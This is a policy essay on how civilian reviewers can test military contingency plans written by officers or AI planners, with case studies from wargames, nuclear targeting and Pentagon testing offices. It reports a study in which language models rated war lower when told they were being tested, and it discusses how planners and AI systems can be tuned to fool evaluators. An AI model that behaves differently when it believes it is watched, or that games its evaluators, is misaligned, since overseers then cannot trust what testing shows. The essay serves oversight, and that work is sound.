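In the 2024–25 academic year, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model for four of its five planning exercises. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a teacher and a graduate of the college, reports the results from surveys and usage records. Students used the model most during mission analysis, the step on which MA-Bench finds many omissions. They were also more eager to use it outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer, for example, used it readily when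 he had to act as a supply or information planner. Students working in their own field often learned nothing new from it.

This is a sensible way to use a source of general knowledge, but it means officers rely on the model most in the areas where they are least able to notice what it has left out. The artillery officer would probably spot a missing gun battery in a brief more easily than a missing fuel depot. Chapa and Cantu don't report whether any plan got better or worse. The college judged the trial by what students learned about the tool, and success "was never measured by whether students developed flawless plans".

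The Army War College had worse results with Donovan, which its staff used in a week-long classified wargame in May 2025. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, write that Donovan guessed movement times from its data instead of calculating them. It also could not reason about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. On the island plan, such a system might report in a well-written paragraph that the last soldier lands on day 7 when the correct answer is day 8, and a reviewer would catch the error only by redoing the calculation.

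The contract that paid for Donovan did not cover fixing these faults, and Wilcox and Pfaff say Donovan's performance did not improve. Newer models and tools that do calculations in separate software may well have fixed them. Their article is therefore better evidence of how slowly a military customer can get a known fault corrected than of what AI planners can do in late 2026.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

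A planner's test results are useful to a Secretary only if the planner behaves the same way in ordinary use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. Chupilkin asked twenty models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each scenario gave a high or low value for the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

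Willingness fell for every model, and the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the added sentence, but only 8 with it. For the other 12, civilian deaths then had the largest effect. Mostly, the models gave less weight to success and public support. They didn't consistently give more weight to civilian deaths.

Chupilkin cautions that this doesn't show deception. His scenarios are very simple, and the models judged whether to fight without writing a plan. The sentence was much blunter than anything in a normal planning request, and it mentioned human values, so a test of logistics might have no such effect. But an official who openly tested an AI planner's values could be misled about how much weight it would give to the chance of success when a staff used it.

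### Planning tools in use in late 2026

The armed forces are adopting AI tools before better tests exist. The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. According to War on the Rocks, the system continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, while people still select the targets. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported that month on continuing concerns about the power and governance of such software. In August the department added ChatGPT Mil, for document-heavy work including planning and logistics, to GenAI.mil, the platform that already offered Google's Gemini.

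Agent Network gives a commander options during operations, when there may be no time for a civilian to review each one. ChatGPT Mil reads hundreds of pages and turns them into a brief, which is closer to what a staff does when writing a contingency plan. Public accounts describe what the tools are for, but not how often their output is right or whether any of it has reached the Secretary in a contingency plan.

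## Reviews that a weak plan finds harder to pass

A Secretary can change what a plan must do to pass review, whether officers or software wrote it, even without knowing how often a planning tool is right. A check is informative when it is harder to pass with a weak plan than with a sound one. Suppose the Secretary asks what day the last soldier would land if the main port closed, and wants to see the ship schedule. A staff that has already surveyed a second port can answer in an afternoon. Otherwise it must first find one, which may take a month but also improves the plan.

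### Giving less weight to evidence that planners can polish

Most of what a Secretary sees reflects both the quality of the plan and the staff's skill at presenting it. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) find that a decision-maker with evidence like this does best to commit in advance to giving it less weight than it will seem to deserve once it arrives.

A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the quality of plans and the staffs' skill at making plans look better each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. The Secretary estimates a plan's quality by multiplying its score by some weight. Staffs gain more from polishing when the score counts for more, so each staff inflates its score by its skill times that weight. All figures are measured from the average, because the Secretary can subtract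 any inflation common to every staff.

| How the Secretary sets the weight | Weight | Average squared error of the estimates | Weight that would have suited those scores best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the scores | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Takes the scores at face value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Adjusts the weight each year until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Commits to a lower weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |

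If the Secretary ignores the scores, staffs have no reason to inflate them, so the scores are honest but he gets no use from them. If he takes them at face value, staffs inflate them so much that his estimates are no better than if he ignored them. If he adjusts the weight he gives them each year to fit the last set of scores, he ends up at 0.68, where neither he nor the staffs have a reason to change. According to Frankel and Kartik's slides, *Improving Information*, trial and error may well lead a reviewer to such a point.

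Committing to a weight of 0.59 reduces the error by another 9 percent, but the commitment is hard to keep. Staffs that expect the lower weight inflate less, so the best weight for their scores is then 0.74, and the Secretary will be tempted to use it. If the staffs expect him to give in, they will go back to inflating. He could write the rule into the planning guidance, for example by stating that the final briefing will count for little beside the calculations, but his successor could drop it. The model assumes that polish never improves a plan and that the reviewer can give a graded response, whereas a Secretary mostly approves a plan or sends it back.

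Polishing also takes officers' time. *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) finds that even rules designed with cheating in mind typically still lead people to falsify, which places a heavy burden on them. The paper derives the best rules among those that give people no reason to falsify. It also gives a condition under which these rules are the best overall, once the burden of falsifying is counted. A Secretary might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate review if it saved every staff a month of work on slides.

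### Choosing the tests after the plan arrives

A staff that knows the Secretary's five usual questions can prepare five answers and stop there. He can prevent this by drawing the questions by lot after the staff has submitted its final version. Suppose 20 different conditions might break the island plan, and he tests it against five of them:

| Conditions the plan can survive | Chance of passing if the staff knows the five questions and has prepared for them | Chance of passing if he draws five by lot |
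|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 100% | Less than 0.01% |
| 10 of 20 | 100% | 1.6% |
| 15 of 20 | 100% | 19% |
| 19 of 20 | 100% | 75% |

The draw is very good at catching plans that are ready only for the usual questions, but it would miss a plan with a single fatal gap, such as the mines, three times in four. A Secretary who suspects a particular weakness should ask about it as well as drawing lots. Someone other than the planning staff also has to write the list of 20 conditions, because officers who never thought of mines won't put them on it. Robust decision making could supply some of the conditions by searching for ones in which the plan fails.

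An unfamiliar test can still miss a fault. Some of the faulty programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues passed every test the judges wrote.

Timing is the main practical difficulty. Under the 2011 rules, several officials saw the commander's slides in the weeks before the Secretary did. The staff would soon learn of a question drawn at the start of those weeks, but one drawn at the end may take weeks to answer if it means rerunning a large campaign model. Staffs could also respond by writing vaguer plans, since a plan can't fail a test about losing a port if it doesn't name the port.

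### Opponents with a reason to win

The officer who plays the enemy in a planning staff's wargame is often a colleague of the planners and may need a good evaluation from them. If the Secretary's office picks the enemy players and writes their evaluations, they have more reason to look for flaws in the plan. The wargame also needs an adjudicator who doesn't work for the planners, because an adjudicator can undo what the enemy players achieve, as the control group could in Millennium Challenge 2002.

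It also matters whom these players report to. The red team that criticized the Iraq plan answered to General McKiernan, who kept his combat plan. A red team that reported to Secretary Rumsfeld would at least have reached the person who was limiting the size of the force, though he might not have listened either.

Independent players are hard to find, because few people know both the enemy's forces and the details of a secret plan. A player whose promotion depends on beating plans may also give the enemy submarines it doesn't own, or report a dozen trivial faults to raise his total. The Secretary could reward only faults that an outside intelligence analyst thinks the enemy could exploit. The analyst will sometimes rule out a move that the enemy would make, so the Secretary should see the rejected faults too.

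### The nuclear war plan behind the briefings

Reviewers can also go beyond the briefing and examine the data the planners used. The best-known case is the civilian review of the US nuclear war plan that Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official, led around the end of the Cold War.

Civilians had long given guidance for this plan. GAO's 1991 fact sheet *Strategic Weapons* describes how presidential guidance led to a policy document from the Secretary of Defense, which set the planning assumptions, attack options and targeting objectives. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then issued more detailed guidance, which a targeting staff at Strategic Air Command (SAC) headquarters in Omaha used to write the plan.

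Since the Kennedy administration, secretaries of defense had asked for limited options, so that a president could choose something other than destroying the whole Soviet Union. Miller had read these requests and noticed that SAC's briefings never included such options. In *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation* (2022), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes a 1989 briefing for the new Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney. The plan called for hitting the Soviet transport network with 725 nuclear weapons, and Cheney asked why. The general giving the briefing said he would get back to him, but never did. Cheney sent Miller to Omaha and told SAC's officers to let him see everything.

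#### What the targeting data showed

| Target | Weapons aimed at it | What made the number excessive |
|---|---|---|
| Everything within fifty miles of Moscow | 689 | Many had a yield of more than a megaton |
| One missile-defense site near Moscow | 69 | The site's interceptors didn't work, as inspectors learned after the Cold War |
| A bomber base in the Arctic | 17 | Bombers could use it for only a few months a year |

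The first figure comes from *The Bomb Still Ticks* (Perkovich 2020), a review of Kaplan's book on nuclear planning. In a Fresh Air interview, *'The Bomb' Presents A 'Secret History' Of Nuclear War Planning In America*, Kaplan himself spoke of 500 weapons aimed at Moscow. The figures may differ because he was counting a smaller area or rounding.

The planners had a reason for each number. The missile-defense site had 68 interceptors, and SAC's intelligence analysts believed each was likely to destroy an incoming warhead. The targeting staff therefore assigned the site 69 warheads to be sure one would get through. To destroy the Soviet tank army, the staff targeted the tanks, the factory that built them, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the plant that processed the ore, and the mine. Some SAC analysts had already pointed out that a few warheads on the central links would cripple such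 a supply chain.

Secrecy inside the system made the excess worse. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb*, Miller's review found three targets that one weapon could have covered, but separate instructions went out for each. Each part of the staff was doing its own calculation correctly, so the total could become absurd without anyone lying.

The most important discovery came when one of Miller's assistants asked a targeting officer whether the cuts in a proposed arms treaty would stop SAC from carrying out its mission. The officer replied that his staff didn't analyze that and wasn't allowed to. They aimed the weapons SAC had at all the targets on the list. The plan was therefore based on how many weapons existed, and nobody had worked out how many the mission required.

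#### What changed

Kaplan told Fresh Air that the United States had about 12,000 strategic nuclear weapons at the time, and that the work of Miller and his staff cut the number to 5,888. They questioned only how many weapons each target needed, not which kinds of target the policy required. The number then fell to about 3,000, as the collapse of the Soviet bloc removed the targets in Eastern Europe and President George H. W. Bush negotiated arms treaties. Kaplan thinks the review made the treaties much easier for the military to accept.

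Accounts differ on when the reform happened. Kaplan says it began under President Reagan. A National Security Archive text reproduced in *US Nukes 4* places a major reform between 1985 and 1988, after which the plans actually reflected presidential guidance. It credits Cheney with further changes, including less extreme requirements for how certain destruction had to be. The review therefore probably took several years, with the 1989 briefing as one step. Most of the striking details come from Kaplan, and the two reviews of his book don't independently confirm them. The Archive's account draws partly on other witnesses, including General Lee Butler, SAC's last commander, who also concluded that something was badly wrong with the targeting.

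The case is strong evidence that access to data helps civilian reviewers. Three decades of guidance and briefings had not shown civilians how the planners chose the numbers, but a small team with full access found out. The case is weaker evidence that planners learn to exploit a review. SAC benefited from a long list of targets, since each new target supported a request for another weapon, but the targeting officer's answer suggests that the planners were following a narrow procedure and not trying to fool the Secretary.

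Miller's access also depended on his knowing the policy documents well enough to notice what was missing, and on Cheney's order, which got him in. Neither advantage passed to later reviewers. Perkovich writes that successive presidents ordered changes to the nuclear plans, but each successor still found them far more destructive than he could accept. When GAO examined the subject in 2012, the Defense Department did not give it the war plan or the key guidance. GAO instead received briefings and information papers, some prepared by the command that wrote the plan.

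Planners can resist even a reviewer with full access by handing over so much data that he can't find what matters, or by leaving their most doubtful judgments out of the files. Cheney made more progress by asking about a single number. A reviewer of the island plan could similarly pick the figure of 800 soldiers a day, ask for the port records behind it, and talk to the officer who entered it in the spreadsheet.

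### How similar operations went

Reference-class forecasting starts from the record of similar operations instead of the details of the plan. The reviewer collects past cases, compares each forecast with its result, and uses the spread of errors to judge the new forecast. Flyvbjerg has promoted the method for construction projects, using his data on past overruns for comparison.

The island plan allows five days for unloading and has two days to spare, so it works if unloading takes up to 1.4 times as long as forecast. Suppose the armed forces have records of 20 earlier deployments through foreign ports, and unloading stayed within 1.4 times the forecast in 12. The Secretary should then start from about a 60 percent chance that the force lands on time, before considering anything an enemy might do. The staff can argue that this port is better than most, but it has to explain why earlier staffs,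 who probably thought the same, were wrong so often.

This method needs little cooperation from the planners and takes only a few days if the records exist. It works best for things that happen often, such as loading ships, getting an ally's permission and repairing aircraft. It works less well for amphibious landings against a modern enemy, because there are few past cases and each enemy reacted differently.

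A staff can game the method by choosing which past cases its plan is compared with. Exercises in friendly ports will give a better record than deployments in a crisis, so the reviewer should choose the comparison cases, or at least ask for results from several sets. A staff can also easily anticipate a fixed correction. If the Secretary multiplies every unloading forecast by 1.4, a staff can cut its forecast from 5 days to 3.6, and the corrected forecast will still be about 5. The correction is based on errors made by people who were not yet adjusting to it, so the reviewer has to keep comparing forecasts with results after introducing it.

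### Scoring written predictions

The Secretary can continue that comparison by requiring staffs to write down predictions that can be checked against later events. A contingency plan may never be used against an enemy, but exercises and smaller operations test many of its parts. The island staff could state the probability that 90 percent of the vehicles will start on the day of an exercise, or that the ally will answer a request for port access within 24 hours.

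A good scoring rule rewards people for stating what they actually believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the officers believe there is a 60 percent chance that the ally will answer in time:

- If they write 60 percent, their expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24.
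- If they write 95 percent to reassure the Secretary, it is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95², or about 0.36.

Planners can't improve their expected score by giving a number other than the one they believe. This helps only if they care about their score as well as about approval. Many of their predictions will be scored after they have left their post, so their record has to follow them to the next one.

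One or two results also prove little. A staff that claims 90 percent confidence in its predictions but is right only 70 percent of the time has a 17 percent chance of getting five out of five right, and about a 4 percent chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 right. Reviewers therefore need many small predictions, which exercises can test far more often than wars can.

Central Command's forecast of troop levels in Iraq was useful because it gave a number and a date, so outsiders could compare it with the real total. The assumption that there would be a credible provisional government would have been harder to check, because people could argue about what counted as credible.

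Planners can protect their scores by predicting only easy things, so the reviewer should write the questions. Planners can also influence the result. If a unit has promised that 90 percent of its vehicles will start, it may spend the week before the check on repairs and neglect everything else.

### Exercises with real units

Testing a plan with a real ship in harbor can reveal faults that nobody thought to include in a model. One full rehearsal could have exposed the incompatible radios before the 1980 raid on Tehran.

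An exercise tests planning best if the commander doesn't know in advance what will go wrong. The Secretary's office could wait until the third morning, when the ships are already at sea, to announce that the main port is closed, and then watch what the staff does. It could also let the opposing commander choose when and where to attack. Scripted exercises still train people to load ships and use radios, but they can't show how well the plan works when something unexpected happens.

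These exercises use a lot of fuel and time, and people sometimes get hurt. Organizers also face pressure to script an exercise when it involves real forces, as they did in Millennium Challenge. An exercise at the actual island might reveal the plan to the enemy, but one at a similar port elsewhere would miss some local problems.

With enough notice of a test, a commander can send his best unit with borrowed spare parts. If someone outside the command picks the unit at random a few days before, the result is better evidence of how the force that would actually go would perform.

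### Keeping verdicts away from AI planners

Developers can apply a similar separation to AI systems by training a planner on outcomes, such as how long ports took to unload ships and which moves worked in exercises, and leaving out reviewers' verdicts on its plans. Training then rewards the system for predicting unloading times correctly, and a Secretary's preference for short timetables doesn't directly affect what it learns.

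This has a drawback, because verdicts contain useful information. If a Secretary returns a plan because it breaks the law or risks too many lives, planners need to know that. Developers could write such limits into instructions that other people can read, instead of letting the system infer them from hundreds of approvals and rejections.

Verdicts can also influence which plans the department gets, even if no developer trains on them. If officers keep approved plans in a folder that the system searches for examples, it will imitate those plans. If the department renews the contract of whichever company's plans pass most often, it is choosing its system based on approvals.

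The second safeguard is to test plans with evaluators that developers did not use in training, such as a different AI judge, a human red team or a simulation with other rules. The rubric and persuasion experiments suggest that a new evaluator is better at exposing tricks that worked on one judge than at resisting general persuasive skill. An evaluator that recalculates the landing dates is harder to persuade than one that only reads the brief.

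An evaluator stays independent only if developers rarely use its results to make choices. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions of its planner and submits the highest-scoring one. Luck alone will make that version's score about 1.9 standard errors too high on average, and the company will have begun to fit its product to the evaluator. The department should therefore keep some evaluators and test cases secret, report few details of the results, and replace the evaluators and test cases regularly.

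### Surprise and candor

Officers may resent this testing, and it could damage the frank early conversation that Dunkin valued in the in-progress reviews. A commander who admits he is worried about the harbor, and then faces a surprise test centered on it, will probably keep his next worry to himself.

One way to reduce the conflict is to do the two activities at different times. The reviews of the mission and the concept could remain working discussions, with no surprise tests and no penalty for changing one's mind, and the draw would come only at the final review. The Secretary could also announce the rules in advance, including the kinds of test and who makes the draw, and keep only the particular questions secret. Officers are more likely to accept surprise tests if every command faces them under the same rules.

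Staffs also need an incentive to disclose flaws. In the example of 20 conditions, a hidden flaw has a 25 percent chance of coming up in the test. A staff that cares only about approval will admit the flaw only if getting caught would hurt it more than four times as much as admitting the flaw. The Secretary can raise the penalty for getting caught, but he can seldom tell whether a staff hid a problem or honestly missed it, so he would also punish honest staffs. It is usually better to make admitting a flaw less damaging, by treating a disclosed weakness as a risk that he may accept or provide more forces to reduce.

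A civilian reviewer can also surprise officers while keeping up a dialogue with them. Churchill's generals could not predict his next question because it depended on their last answer. This approach takes a civilian with plenty of time and an interest in detail. Surprise and dialogue conflict less when the planner is AI software, because testers can rerun it a thousand times without damaging anyone's trust, though the officers who rely on it may still feel that they are being judged.

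### Independent offices since 2025

Most of these remedies need people who understand war and don't work for the planner. The Pentagon has had two prominent offices with some of that independence. One checked whether the weapons that plans depend on actually work, and the other compared American forces with those of possible enemies. Neither was responsible for approving contingency plans. In 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut back the first office and ordered the second closed.

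#### The weapons-testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. His reason, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good weapons. He also expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that it might speed up fielding but risked losing critical independent oversight.

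A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle, and some lacked the expertise for the weapons assigned to them. GAO says in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide.

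A letter of 12 August 2026 to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives more of GAO's findings:

| | Before the reorganization | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 126 | 30 |
| Weapons programs under oversight | 265 | 173 |

The first row includes vacant positions, which probably explains why Military Times gave a smaller figure of 94 people for the whole office. The cuts may not fully explain the shorter list in the second row, since GAO mentions several factors. The office also lost support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that managed its test data, and staff had no access to the central collection for about two months.

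The letter objects that the department had given no analysis to justify the cuts as of May 2026, and that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. It also argues that the department is not meeting Congress's requirement to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. It asks Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the reports.

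Hegseth's argument about speed deserves some weight, because soldiers also suffer when a good weapon arrives late, and GAO did find some streamlining. But there is strong evidence that the office can now check less. GAO warned that this raises the risk of undocumented faults, which leaves open whether a faulty weapon has already entered service.

#### The Office of Net Assessment

The Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compared American military strength with that of other countries, often looking decades ahead. Breaking Defense obtained a memo of 13 March 2025 that reassigned the office's staff and canceled its contracts (*Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). The Pentagon's spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to match its strategic priorities and focus resources on the most pressing threats (Bertuca,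 *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025).

Critics replied that the office was valuable because it didn't follow the priorities of the day. CNAS (2025) credited the office's analysts with recognizing China's military ambitions decades before most of Washington did. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025) warned that the closure would favor short-term concerns and raise the risk of miscalculation. A long-range office wouldn't have reviewed the island's unloading schedule, but people who study an enemy for decades would make good opponents in a wargame.

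The office may exist again. *Office of Net Assessment*, Kris Yotam's wiki copy of a Wikipedia article from March 2026, says the department restored it with a smaller budget. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how independent the restored office is.

#### Testing AI systems

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department is also adopting AI faster than it is building the means to test it. The department's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release and lets a board waive testing rules that are not in law. A presidential memorandum in June made reliable and controllable AI one of its four aims, but assigned no office or funding to achieve it.

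Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers had to be removed. They argue that rushed evaluation will defeat its own purpose, because operators won't trust a model whose faults nobody has identified. Thirty days could be enough to run a planner through existing secret test cases, but not to recruit independent experts, write the cases and check the judges. Someone would have to do that work before the model came out.
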